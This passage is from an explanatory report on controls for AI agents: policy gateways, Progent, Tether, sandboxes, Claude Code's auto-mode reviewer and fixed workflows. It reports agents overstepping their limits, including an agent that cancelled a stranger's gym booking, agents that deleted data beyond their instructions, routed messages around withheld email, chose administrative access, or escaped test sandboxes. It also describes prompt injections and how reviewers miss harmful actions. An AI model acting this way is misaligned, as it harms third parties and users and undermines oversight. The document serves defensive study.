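The reply passes back through the gateway before it reaches the model. If the agent looked up a supplier, the gateway can drop records that belong to other cases, remove fields such as a home address, and mask anything in the free text that looks like a password. Masking free text is the least reliable of these steps, because pattern matching will miss some passwords.

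### A rule for the dispute agent

A short rule can limit whom the dispute agent pays, how much and what for:

```
permit release_payment by dispute-agent when
  payee:    account = account on file for the supplier
            and account unchanged for 30 days
  amount:   currency = currency of the invoice
            and amount <= 500 EUR
            and amount <= shortfall recorded on the case
  purpose:  code = "invoice shortfall"
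            and case is open
            and no earlier payment has the same reference
otherwise refuse
```

Software cannot judge a purpose as a person would. The rule replaces it with facts that the engine can look up in records the agent cannot edit. Suppose a clerk has recorded a shortfall of 400 euros on invoice 7734, and the agent makes one of these calls:

| Payee | Amount | Purpose code | Result |
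|---|---|---|---|
| Account on file | 400 euros | Invoice shortfall | Allowed |
| New account from the supplier's latest email | 400 euros | Invoice shortfall | Refused: the account is not on file |
| Account on file | 430 euros, including 30 euros of interest for late payment | Invoice shortfall | Refused: the amount exceeds the recorded shortfall |

The gateway rejects the new account however persuasive the email was. It also rejects the interest, which the firm may well owe, so a person must change the rule or pay the 30 euros by hand. The gateway would still let the allowed payment through if the clerk had recorded the shortfall based on a forged delivery note.

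The nightly script could use much of this rule unchanged: the account conditions, the currency check, the ban on paying the same reference twice, and the refusal of everything else. The account conditions would stop the script from paying a bank account number that the fixed workflow had misread, and the currency check would stop it from paying a yen invoice in dollars. The remaining lines would need to change. The script pays whole invoices, so its cap would be higher, and the rule would check for a matching purchase order instead of the open case and its shortfall.

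One rule system can cover both kinds of agent in practice. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that governs more than 20 AI agents and 60 scripted "playbooks" at a large cloud provider. Its rules can refer to values inside a call, so a team can block any change to an environment whose name begins with "prod-". Playbooks may make certain changes to the core network, but AI agents may only read from it and must pass any change to a playbook. Malik and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, report no unauthorized changes in eight months, but they were evaluating their own system, and the count cannot include changes that nobody detected.

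### Progent: rules that change during a task

An agent that does many jobs needs different rules for each, and writing them all by hand would take too long. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write the rules and uses ordinary software to control how they change.

A Progent rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments. Rules that forbid a call override rules that allow it, and Progent blocks any call that no rule covers. The model writes the first set of rules from the user's request, before it has read anything an attacker could have planted. If Anna Weber asks the agent to deal with the latest email from supplier 2081, the first rules might allow only a search for that email. If the email mentions a delivery note, the model proposes new rules that also let the agent read from the document archive.

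A *solver*, a program that settles questions of logic, then compares the two sets. Let A(P) be the set of all tool calls that a policy P allows. Progent applies a new policy P′ automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

or, in words, if the old policy already allowed every call that the new one allows. A change from "read any delivery note" to "read delivery note 55" meets this condition. Access to the archive does not, because it adds calls, so it needs approval. If a prompt injection in the email leads the model to propose permission to make payments, the solver detects that widening too. The solver cannot distinguish a legitimate widening from a malicious one, so this decision falls to whoever approves the request.

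Shi and colleagues tested Progent using GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, both to run the agent and to write the rules. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks with planted instructions, attacks succeeded in 39.9% of cases without a defence and 1.0% with Progent. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Agents completed about as many legitimate tasks with Progent as without it.

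In these runs, a simulated careless user approved every widening, so the solver's guarantee never took effect and the low rates reflect the quality of the model's rules. The initial rules alone, without updates, reduced the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every widening, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of updates widened permissions, so that person had few requests to read.

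*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete hand-written rules, and that hostile text could cause an update to loosen them. The second objection seems to concern an earlier version of Progent, and the solver addresses it as long as the approver is careful. The guarantees still depend on correct rules, whether a person or a model writes them.

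### Out-of-band policy enforcement: a ceiling set by the owner

Progent lets an organisation set permanent rules that take precedence over those for a single task. Millstone and colleagues base their whole design, *out-of-band policy enforcement*, on this kind of ranking. The team responsible for a data source writes an owner policy, which sets the most that any agent may do there. The builder of a particular agent can add an agent policy, which can remove permissions but not add them.

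If the payments team sets a limit of 1,000 euros and the builder of the dispute agent sets 5,000, the agent can pay at most 1,000. Replies likewise contain only the records and fields that both policies allow. Millstone and colleagues prove that an agent policy can never allow more than the owner policy does, provided that every call goes through the gateway and the connector describes it correctly. In the invoice office, the owner policy would be the natural place for the rules that suit both the script and the dispute agent.

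The evaluation tested two Anthropic and two OpenAI models on 71 tasks in the simulated Jira and ServiceNow, for 3,621 runs across all configurations. A run failed if protected data reached the model, if an exact protected value appeared in the final answer, or if a forbidden change went through. With prompt rules alone, 57.6% of runs failed. Adding the gateway lowered that to 0.2%. Some scenarios had more variants than others, so Millstone and colleagues also calculated the results with each scenario weighted equally. With this weighting, the gateway cut the failure rate by 41.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9).

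In the few leaks that remained, agents inferred hidden data without bypassing the gateway. In four runs, an agent worked out a hidden email address from a person's name and the company's usual address format. In another run, an agent searched repeatedly on a hidden field and learned its contents from the number of matches.

### Sandboxes and limits on outgoing traffic

Rules about arguments do little to restrict an agent that can run any command, because the text of a command may not show which files it will read or which sites it will contact. The firm can run such an agent in a sandbox instead.

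AWS runs each agent in a small virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, so that one agent cannot read another's data. Outgoing network traffic is also limited, typically by a proxy that blocks requests to any host not on an approved list. If the dispute agent can contact only the payment service, the document archive and the mail server, a hijacked agent cannot upload contracts to an attacker's website. It can still attach them to an email, so the mail tool needs its own rule about recipients. Both measures also suit the nightly script, and are easier to set up there because an engineer can find the hosts it needs by reading the code.

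### Tether: rules that depend on earlier actions

A list of approved hosts does not distinguish harmless data from secret data sent to the same host. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that may upload a status report to an outside site but must not send out the company's server inventory. The agent uploads the report, copies the inventory into the report file, and uploads the file again. Both uploads use the same command, so a rule that examines each command alone must allow both or refuse both.

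Tether, developed mainly at Google and Google DeepMind, runs each command in a temporary layer over the file system, holds any outgoing traffic at a proxy, and records what the command asks the operating system to do. It then translates these records into simple actions, such as "copy file A to file B" or "upload file B to site C", and checks them against the policy. If the policy allows them, Tether makes the file changes permanent and releases the traffic; otherwise it discards both.

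Every file has a label, such as Public or Sensitive, and a copy takes on the label of its source. After the agent copies the inventory into the report, the report becomes Sensitive and Tether blocks the next upload. If a program reads a Sensitive file and then writes to another file, Tether labels the second file Sensitive even if nothing sensitive went into it, because Tether cannot follow the data inside the program.

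The rules are written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. Sistla and colleagues proved seven properties of their 24-rule policy, including that secret data never reaches an outside host, however many actions the agent takes. But the proofs start from the derived actions and assume that the software deriving them is correct. Early versions of that software had gaps, such as failing to detect hard links (which give one file two names), and an AI attacker succeeded in 40% of attempts. It never succeeded against the third version. Tether's rules therefore meet Anderson's requirement that people can verify the monitor, but the much larger tracing software beneath them does not.

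The main evaluation replayed recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks. Tether blocked all 344 attacks within its scope. It also blocked 2.3% of harmless runs on one benchmark and 5.0% on the other, or 4.7% overall. Some of these false alarms came from searches that opened every file on the machine, including secret ones. The Auto Mode of Anthropic's Claude Code, in which a language model reviews each command, caught 91.6% of the same attacks and blocked 9.7% of the harmless runs. When given Tether's policy as written guidance, Auto Mode caught 89.2% of the attacks and blocked 3.5% of the harmless runs, fewer than Tether did.

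The choice of runs favoured Tether, because a run was in scope only if Tether could trace every action in it. This excluded background processes, database queries, and malicious edits to files that the agent was free to change. Sistla and colleagues found that 28.2% of runs on one benchmark and 22.1% on the other needed someone or something to read the content, which no formal rule can do.

The three evaluations used different attacks and counted different things as failures, so their percentages do not rank the designs. The designs also suit different agents:

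| | Progent | Out-of-band policy enforcement | Tether |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it checks | Tool names and arguments | Arguments, plus the records and fields in replies | What a command does to files, network and privileges |
| Who writes the rules | A language model, under optional fixed rules | The data owner, then the agent's builder | Engineers, with help from a language model |
| How permissions can widen | Someone approves an update | The builder loosens the agent policy, up to the owner's ceiling | Someone edits the policy or the labels |
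| Use of earlier actions | Only through updates to the rules | None in the version tested | Labels follow data from file to file |
| Best fit | Agents with varied tasks | Agents that share business data | Agents that run commands |

### Who writes the rules, and how much work they block

Good rules take time to develop. Sistla and colleagues note that practical policies for SELinux, an access-control system for Linux, took about five years. A language model drafted Tether's rules, and the team revised them against benchmark runs until they no longer blocked too much harmless work. A firm whose work differs from the benchmark tasks should expect more false alarms at first.

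The people who run a tool usually know best which calls are dangerous. When Malik and colleagues moved rule-writing from a central group to the teams that own each tool, the median time to change a rule fell from 5.3 days to 0.8, and conflicts between rules fell from 8.2 a month to 1.4. They caution that this works only if those teams know enough about security. AWS lets teams draft rules in plain language and then review the formal version, though the reviewer still has to notice any differences between the formal rule and what the team meant. AWS also expects that specialised agents may eventually replace some fixed rules, because people will struggle to manage complex rules.

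Estimates of how much useful work fixed rules prevent vary widely. In the tests by Millstone and colleagues, agents fulfilled 79.1% of requests with prompt rules alone and 60.9% with the gateway. Part of the drop was intentional, since 12 of the 71 tasks involved something that the gateway should refuse or hold. Many of the requests fulfilled without the gateway had also exposed protected data. The share of runs that were both useful and safe, as judged partly by a language model, rose from 22.0% to 58.9%. Malik and colleagues report that their system wrongly refused only 0.3% of legitimate operations, but its agents do mostly routine work and had months to adjust. Fixed rules probably prevent the least useful work where tasks repeat. They prevent more in the invoice office, where the dispute agent handles cases that nobody foresaw, such as the unpaid interest.

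A policy engine applies a wrong rule as reliably as a right one. If the payments team types a ceiling of 10,000 euros instead of 1,000, every agent policy that relies on the ceiling is too loose. Software can find rules that contradict each other or never apply, but it cannot check what the team intended. Even when the rules are right, the systems around them can be faulty. In 116 of the runs by Millstone and colleagues, the simulated service mishandled searches that the gateway had narrowed, and in 65 of them it searched more widely than it should have. Leaving out those runs barely changed the overall result, but a real service with the same fault could return records that the policy excludes. Sandboxes can also fail. In 2026, agents in security tests at OpenAI and Anthropic reached real organisations' systems from environments that should have contained them.

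A rule that is too loose may go unnoticed, as Saltzer and Schroeder warned, so a firm has to look for it. After every change to the rules, the connectors or the network, the firm can test the gateway with forbidden requests, such as a payment to an unknown account.

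## View three: trained judgement and model reviewers as controls

A firm can test its gateway only with forbidden requests that someone has thought of. The dispute agent is useful because it finds routes that nobody listed, and some of those routes can do harm without breaking a rule. On the third view, such an agent needs some controls that exercise judgement. Developers can train the model to recognise when it should stop and ask, and can have a second model review actions before they run.

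Anthropic (2026) argued for both trained judgement and model reviewers as controls in its March response to NIST's request for comments on agent security. The company sells the models that would supply the judgement, and it asked NIST in the same response to avoid prescriptive technical mandates, so it has an interest in the outcome.

### Harm without an attacker

In its request, NIST mentioned harm from models that nobody has tampered with. Anthropic complains that the agency's published guidance has no category for such harm, because it deals with attacks by outsiders and deliberate misuse. Anthropic gives three examples of an agent that works normally, stays within its permissions and pursues the user's goal, but still does something the user never meant to authorise.

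In the first, a user tells an agent to delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a certain person, meaning only that person's emails from the last month. The agent deletes every email that fits either description. Suppose 600 emails arrived last month, 200 came from that person, and 30 fit both descriptions. The user expects to lose 30 emails but loses 770. The agent's reading is arguably the more literal one, and permission to delete email allows the deletions under either reading.

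In the second, an agent without access to email needs to pass on a message, so it writes the message into the description of a calendar invite for a one-on-one meeting. If the firm withheld email to stop the agent from contacting people, the agent can still do so. A rule about invite descriptions would close this gap, but someone would have to notice the gap first.

The third agent has no access to the personnel system. It works out employees' salaries by combining budget documents, public information and offer letters in shared storage. It is allowed to read every document it uses, so a check on each request would find nothing wrong.

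Anthropic adds that the US government's definition of a security incident depends on whether an act was "without lawful authority", and that all seven examples in NIST's guide to incident response begin with an attacker. A security team that follows the guide will look for stolen credentials and strange network traffic, but these three agents produce neither. Microsoft also told NIST that the definition does not fit an authorised agent that causes harm, according to *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), a review of the responses.

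Traditional software can also cause this kind of harm. A script that pays a yen invoice in dollars acts within its permissions, with no attacker involved. Anthropic's claim that such harm "barely existed" before is too strong. But a reviewer can find the script's error in its code before the first run, and can't find the calendar route that way because no one wrote it down.

### The gym-booking case

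In August 2026, ABC News in Australia reported on a man named Andrew who had asked an AI agent to book him a gym class. The next day the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), the government's cyber security agency, published advice on the case. Andrew was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, with Anthropic's Claude as its model. According to NDTV's *AI Assistant Hacks Gym Booking System*, the agent first found a way to book classes months further ahead than the gym allowed.

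Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked the agent whether he could move up. The agent found it could cancel other people's places, removed the person at the top of the list, and reported that Andrew was now third. When he asked it to put the person back, it replied, "I have no way to restore them," according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system*.

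ASD treats the case as an example of *specification gaming*, in which an agent finds a shortcut that technically achieves an objective but conflicts with what the user intended. One difference from Anthropic's examples is that the gym had never agreed to what the agent did. IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* explains that the website showed members the booking limits, but its software did not enforce them or check who was cancelling whose place.

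A fixed rule in the gym's software would have protected the stranger, but Andrew couldn't add one. He could have limited his own agent to bookings in his name. That limit is obvious in hindsight, but few people would think of it before asking an agent to book a morning class.

The case also casts some doubt on trained caution. Anthropic trains Claude to be careful with steps it cannot undo, but when Andrew asked only whether something was possible, Claude cancelled a stranger's place and mentioned it afterwards.

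### Training a model to stop and ask

Anthropic describes three behaviours that developers can build into an agent, partly through training and partly through the product around the model.

The first is to ask the user when their wishes are unclear. If a supplier's claim could refer to either of two invoices, the dispute agent should ask Anna Weber which one she means. She then gets a question when the model detects a problem, instead of at every payment.

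The second is to present a plan before acting. Claude Code has a Plan Mode in which the agent can read files and ask questions but cannot change anything until the user has seen its plan. Weber might notice in a five-line plan that the agent intends to pay before checking for a credit note. Anthropic concedes that plans help only if they are short enough for people to read.

The third is to flag actions that are hard to reverse, such as deleting a database or writing to a large mailing list, even when the user's instruction could be read as permission. A tool's description can help by marking an action as destructive. But the model often cannot see the circumstances that determine whether an action matters. For example, deleting a folder of old delivery notes is harmless if another copy exists.

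The main evidence for this caution comes from Anthropic's study of how people use Claude Code. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification on 16.4% of turns, more than twice as often as on the simplest ones. Its questions also increased faster with complexity than user interruptions did. This suggests that the model can detect to some degree when a task is difficult.

The figure doesn't show that Claude asks at the right moments, because it doesn't count the times Claude should have asked and didn't. Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong points and that product design affects the rate. Many of the questions also have little to do with permission. An agent can ask which of two ways to delete a file the user prefers without asking whether to delete it. Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents?*, a software vendor's summary of the study, reports that the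 most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35%), and that 13% of stops were to clarify a vague request.

A more direct test gives agents harmless requests with an unstated limit. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (*Overeager Coding Agents*, 2026) built 500 such scenarios and ran them about 7,500 times on four coding agents. In one, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder containing two junk files and an old-looking file with the only copy of some passwords. A cautious agent would delete the junk and ask about the old file, but three of the four agents deleted the passwords too.

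Agents overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs in the three products that let them continue freely, and in 0.2% to 4.5% in OpenHands, which asks before continuing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the product it ran in. In paired scenarios, Claude Code never overstepped when the request spelled out what it could touch, but did so in 17.1% of runs when Qu and colleagues removed that passage. They included only scenarios that could catch a careless agent, so these rates are weak evidence of how often agents overstep in ordinary work.

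### A second model that reviews actions

An agent that fails to detect that it is exceeding its authority will not request approval, so some developers add a second model to check its actions. Claude Code's auto mode is a widely deployed example, and became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans in August 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the design.

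Read-only tools and edits to files inside the user's project go ahead without review. The reviewer checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services. A fast first stage answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it blocks the action, a slower second stage reasons through the same material and makes the final decision. The reviewer compares the action with more than twenty blocking rules, considers a short list of exceptions, and then judges whether the user authorised that specific action.

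A policy engine cannot make that last judgement. In an incident at Anthropic, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a software project). The agent prepared to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. The reviewer's instructions are to treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. The reviewer must also treat "can we fix this?" as a question, not an order. That rule should have blocked the cancellation if applied to Andrew's request, but OpenClaw is a different program.

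When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or twenty in one session, auto mode hands the decision to a person. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), scheduled runs on Anthropic's cloud normally start in auto mode, and an unattended run that reaches either limit waits until someone opens the session and answers.

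Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives examples of actions the reviewer has blocked inside the company. In one, the agent tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed. In another, someone asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control.

### What the error rates mean over 1,000 actions

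Anthropic tested the complete reviewer on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, and it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out. The 17% is the most relevant figure for overstepping, but the sample is so small that the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

Let *h* be the share of actions that are harmful. At these rates, over 1,000 actions, the reviewer misses 1,000 × *h* × 0.17 harmful ones and blocks 1,000 × (1 − *h*) × 0.004 harmless ones. Anthropic does not give a value for *h* in ordinary use, so the values in this table are assumptions.

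| Assumed share of harmful actions | Harmful actions in 1,000 | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.2 | 4.0 | 17% |
| 1% | 10 | 1.7 | 4.0 | 68% |
| 5% | 50 | 8.5 | 3.8 | 92% |

If ten of 1,000 actions are harmful, the reviewer stops about eight. If its misses are independent of one another, there is an 84% chance that at least one harmful action gets through (1 − 0.83¹⁰). This may be a worthwhile tradeoff for a coding agent whose work is easy to restore. For an agent that can empty a bank account, the firm also has to consider the worst single action that the permissions allow.

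The first stage alone would miss fewer harmful actions (6.6%) but would block 8.5% of harmless ones. Again assuming that 1% of actions are harmful, adding the second stage prevents about 80 needless blocks per 1,000 actions and lets through about one more harmful action. A coding team would probably accept that trade-off. The finance manager might not, since a needless block on a payment wastes a few minutes and the money from a wrong payment can be impossible to recover.

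Other tests of auto mode give very different results. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 128 deliberately ambiguous requests to cancel jobs, restart services and delete files or branches. Of the agent's 253 actions, 142 went beyond what the user had authorised. Auto mode let 81.0% of those through and blocked 19.8% of the acceptable ones, according to BestHub's summary, *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* At those rates, auto mode would miss eight of the ten harmful actions in the example and needlessly block almost 200 others.

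The harness never sent 93 of the 253 actions to the reviewer, and these account for 51 of the 115 misses. The reviewer also missed 70.3% of the harmful actions that it reviewed. A language model did most of the labelling, with human checks, and many requests were vague enough that people might disagree about what they permitted.

Anthropic has since given the reviewer more information, such as whether a code repository is public. In a later test with planted commands, it caught 89% of them, and its miss rate against attacks designed by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, fell from 12% to 7%. Auto mode also caught most of the attacks when Sistla and colleagues compared it with Tether. The reviewer seems to do well when an action looks dangerous in itself and badly when the danger depends on what the user meant. Unfortunately, according to view three, judgement is needed for the second kind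 of action.

### Shared mistakes and missing context

A reviewer can make the same mistake as the agent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. In one case, a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code), and the agent took this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. The reviewer accepted the same words as consent. Anthropic tried rewriting the reviewer's instructions to correct this, but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

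The 17% already includes such shared mistakes, because it comes from actions that agents actually attempted. But it applies only to the models in that test. A new agent model may make mistakes that the reviewer is worse at recognising, so a firm needs to repeat the measurement when either model changes.

If a supplier's email contains a prompt injection and the reviewer reads it, the email may mislead both the agent and the reviewer. Auto mode avoids this by withholding the results of tool calls from the reviewer. It also withholds the agent's own explanations, which might persuade the reviewer to approve. With less evidence, the reviewer cannot tell, for example, whether a job number came from a search or the agent made it up. In the invoice office, the reviewer would see a payment to a new bank account but not the email that supplied the account number.

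A reviewer that reads the full conversation can still lack information it needs to judge a command. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built 102 coding tasks in which an ordinary command runs a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each task has a twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. When their reviewer read the full conversation, it blocked many of the dangerous commands, but it also blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. Auto mode blocked few twins, but 62.7% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm, compared with 71.6% without a reviewer. Auto mode used an OpenAI model as its reviewer in this test, so the result reflects auto mode's design more than Anthropic's own model.

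Wu and colleagues then built Caper, which runs each command in a sandbox without a network connection and gives their reviewer a short report of files changed, secrets read and connections attempted. If the reviewer objects, Caper restores the earlier state. The share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm fell to 7.8%, and Caper blocked only 1.0% of the twins. Having a model predict the effects from the files also reduced harm, but it still blocked 61.8% of the twins, so Caper's low blocking rate came from showing the reviewer the real effects.

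Caper resembles Tether, but it has a model judge the effects against the user's request instead of applying formal rules. It can therefore allow a deletion in one task and refuse the same deletion in another. Neither can try out a bank transfer, because the sandbox cannot recall money from another bank. Caper also would not help with the forged delivery note, because the trial would show only a 400-euro payment to a known supplier, which is what Weber asked for.

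### Four layers

The best reply to these failures is that nobody has to rely on the reviewer alone. Anthropic divides an agent into four layers, the model, its tools, the harness and the environment it runs in, and argues that controls at each layer catch different failures. In the invoice office, they might look like this:

| Layer | Example of a control | What it can stop | What can still get through |
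|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The agent asks Weber when two documents disagree | A guess about an unclear claim | A mistake the model is confident about |
| Tools | The agent has no tool for changing bank details | Any change to a supplier's account number | A wrong payment to the right account |
| Harness | A second model reviews each payment | An unusual payment that no rule forbids | A misreading that both models share |
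| Environment | A sandbox allows traffic only to approved hosts | An upload of contracts to an unknown site | A contract attached to a permitted email |

Adding layers helps most when their mistakes are unrelated. Suppose a fixed rule stops five of the ten harmful actions in the earlier example. If the reviewer misses 17% of the other five, fewer than one gets through on average. But the rule probably stops the most obvious cases, which the reviewer would have caught anyway. The remaining five are harder, so the real improvement is likely to be smaller.

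Anthropic writes that the harness and the environment determine how much damage a failure can do, and that designs which depend on perfect model behaviour "will eventually fail". It does not claim that judgement should be the main control. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, other companies told NIST much the same, with Perplexity and CrowdStrike among those that wanted at least one layer of fixed rules outside the model. Auto mode has also moved towards fixed rules. Its reviewer is now supposed to refuse a category of actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, even if the user asks for them.

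AWS, on the opposing side, also concedes part of view three's case, as it expects that specialised agents may eventually replace some fixed rules. Rules would still be needed, because an agent that controls other agents is itself a reasoning agent, and something has to limit what it can approve.

On present evidence, a model reviewer is worth adding to the limits that a policy engine enforces because it can catch some of the harm those limits allow, but it is a poor substitute for them. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

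### Code review and testing for scripts

None of these controls is useful for the nightly script. The script has no model to train, and it never chooses between two readings of a request, because an engineer made those judgements in advance when writing the code. A model reviewer with auto mode's false-alarm rate would block about four correct payments in every 1,000. It might notice a 10,000-dollar payment for a 10,000-yen invoice, but a test can find that error before any money moves.

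In *code review*, a second engineer reads the script and looks for ways it could pay the wrong amount or supplier. In testing, the team runs it on invoices with known answers. One test might give it an invoice for 10,000 yen and an order for 10,000 dollars and check that it refuses to pay. Others might give it the same invoice twice, or an invoice one cent above the order. The team can also run the script on last month's invoices, without access to the bank, and compare its payments with those the clerks approved.

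A test that passes will keep passing until someone changes the code or the systems it uses, so the team repeats the tests after every change. A language model can help find faults at this stage, and ASD suggests that organisations use AI in quality assurance and scan their software for vulnerabilities. Here the model reviews the code before release and has no part in the nightly run.

The gym's booking system was ordinary software of this kind. A tester could have found its fault by signing in as one member and trying to cancel another member's place.

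## View four: scripts by default, reasoning agents for low-risk work

Code review and testing work best on software whose steps are written in advance. On the fourth view, a firm's first control is therefore its choice of agent. The firm uses a script for any job a script can do. If one step needs a language model, the firm puts that step inside a fixed workflow. It uses a reasoning agent only for the remaining work, and only where a mistake is easy to undo.

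*LLM-as-Code* (2026) argues that loops, branches and sequences are correct only if software executes them exactly as specified, so a program that picks each step by probability is the wrong tool for them. If a model chooses the right next step with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it gets all *n* steps of a job right with probability *pⁿ*. At 99% per step, that is 82% for a 20-step job and 61% for a 50-step job. A better model raises *p* but does not bring it to 1. The formula is pessimistic because agents often notice and correct their mistakes, but they cannot undo some actions, such as a payment that has left the bank.

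Reliability was also why most of the teams interviewed for *Measuring Agents in Production* kept their agents to predefined workflows.

### What the six agencies advise

In May 2026, ASD's Australian Cyber Security Centre published guidance on agentic AI with two US agencies, CISA and the NSA, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies advise organisations never to give agentic AI broad or unrestricted access, and to use it only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks".

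The agencies sort the risks into five groups. *Privilege* risks come from excessive access. In their example, an attacker compromises a minor tool used by a procurement agent that can reach payments, email and contracts. The attacker inherits the agent's access and approves payments under a trusted name, so the logs look normal. *Design and configuration* risks include checking a permission once at start-up and relying on the result for the rest of the run. *Behaviour* risks arise from how the agent pursues its goal, as when an agent told to maximise uptime turns off security updates to avoid reboots. *Structural* risks come from connections between agents, where one agent's invented answer becomes another's input. *Accountability* risks appear when several agents each make part of a decision and nobody can tell which one caused a wrong payment.

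The first two can affect a script fully, as they did Hardy's compiler. Replacing a reasoning agent with a script mainly reduces the behaviour risks and makes the cause of an error easier to trace. The firm still needs the identity and access rules from view one.

For repetitive work, the agencies suggest considering other solutions that may carry less risk, including dropping low-value processes. The invoice office might avoid many disputes without an agent by refusing invoices that have no order number.

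The agencies also write that agentic AI can automate repetitive, well-defined and low-risk tasks, but a script usually does those better. A reasoning agent is more useful for low-risk work that is too varied to script, such as finding the documents for a case. The agencies' advice is also less strict than it first appears, since it includes controls for high-impact actions, such as human approval, and recommends widening an agent's access in phases.

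### Amazon's four scopes of agency

"Low-risk" leaves much to judgement. AWS, in *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* (2025), offers a finer scale. It separates *agency*, the range of things a system may do, from *autonomy*, how far it acts without a person. An agent that can change many systems but needs consent for each change has high agency and low autonomy. AWS illustrates its four scopes with a system that arranges meetings:

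| Scope | What the system does | Controls that the scope adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No agency | Reads calendars on request and suggests times | Read-only access, fixed steps, checks on data passed between steps |
| 2. Prescribed agency | Sends an invitation after a person agrees | Verified identity for approvers, approvals that expire, records of each recommendation and decision |
| 3. Supervised agency | Books the best time on request, without asking again | An identity and delegated authority for the agent, a sandbox for tool calls, live monitoring, a kill switch |
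| 4. Full agency | Reads in meeting notes that six people agreed to meet, and books a time unprompted | Continuous identity checks, automatic containment of unusual behaviour, an override that the agent cannot disable |

The dispute agent is in Scope 3 when Anna Weber hands it a case and in Scope 4 when it works through the queue unprompted. If it may read on its own but must ask before it changes anything, it is in Scope 2. AWS recommends starting in Scope 1 or 2 and moving up as the organisation gains experience. It also warns that people do no less work in the higher scopes, because they approve fewer actions but spend more time on audits and validation. A firm that gives an agent more freedom to save staff time will therefore have to spend some of that time on these checks.

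Some common automation does not fit the scale. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) describes established business platforms on which staff build workflows from ready-made blocks. Some blocks now call a model to draft replies, summarise messages or route them, and the workflows typically run unattended after an event or at a set time. The office's invoice workflow is one example. It follows a fixed path, as in Scope 1, but it starts by itself and writes to a database, which Scope 1 excludes. The firm has to judge it by what its output can trigger, which here is the nightly payments.

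### A fixed workflow with one model step

The code in a fixed workflow can reject any model answer that does not fit a *schema*, a written description of the permitted fields and values. A schema for supplier disputes might look like this:

```
claim:    short payment, late interest, duplicate invoice or other
invoice:  a number that exists in the invoice database
amount:   more than 0, at most the invoice total
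```

The workflow would reject an invoice number that the model made up, and the schema has no field for a new bank account. But if the supplier claims 400 euros and the model returns 430, the answer still fits the schema and the workflow accepts it.

*Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of design on 5,680 invoices, many of them badly scanned. Code that used only text patterns correctly extracted 20.3% of key fields, such as the date and the total. A fixed workflow that called a model for the extraction reached 80.0%, the same as giving the model the whole job, and its median time was 2.7 seconds instead of 6.3. The workflow was also more accurate on the individual lines of each invoice, at 80.4% against 74.5%. Fixing the steps in advance therefore did not reduce accuracy, but the extraction still needed a model.

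One key field in five was still wrong. A schema catches few of these errors because a wrong date still has the format of a date. Range checks help a little. In a health insurance example, the code sends an implausible blood-sugar value to a person. The invoice office would still need its checks against purchase orders and accounts on file. Some of the team work for XY.AI Labs, the company behind the tested system.

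Fixing the steps in advance can also improve results. In *Blueprint First, Model Second*, Qiu, Ye and colleagues (2025) had experts write a procedure as code and used the model only for bounded subtasks. Most attempts still failed, but the system's final pass rate was 35.56%, against 18.00% for ATLAS, an earlier agent system using the same model.

The design works only if someone knows the stages in advance. In customs classification, for example, the tariff's levels can serve as the stages. *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (2026) uses code to lead the model from chapter to heading to subheading.

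### A plan fixed before the agent reads anything

When nobody has written the steps, the model can write them before it reads any outside text. For example, if Weber asks for a reply to supplier 2081, the model lists the steps: fetch the email, fetch the delivery note, compare the amounts, draft an answer. Code then runs these steps. The email can supply a value for a step but cannot add a step, which also limits the effect of hostile text.

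In *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems*, Dhage (2026) made agents submit a plan in a set format, which code checked before any tool ran. He tested two small models on an invented loan calculation and an invented contract review, with 100 runs of each combination. Without constraints, 42% to 91% of runs exactly matched the most common record, compared with 98% to 100% with the checked plan. The agents with the checked plan used 15% to 17% fewer tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for, but one model took 41% to 47% longer.

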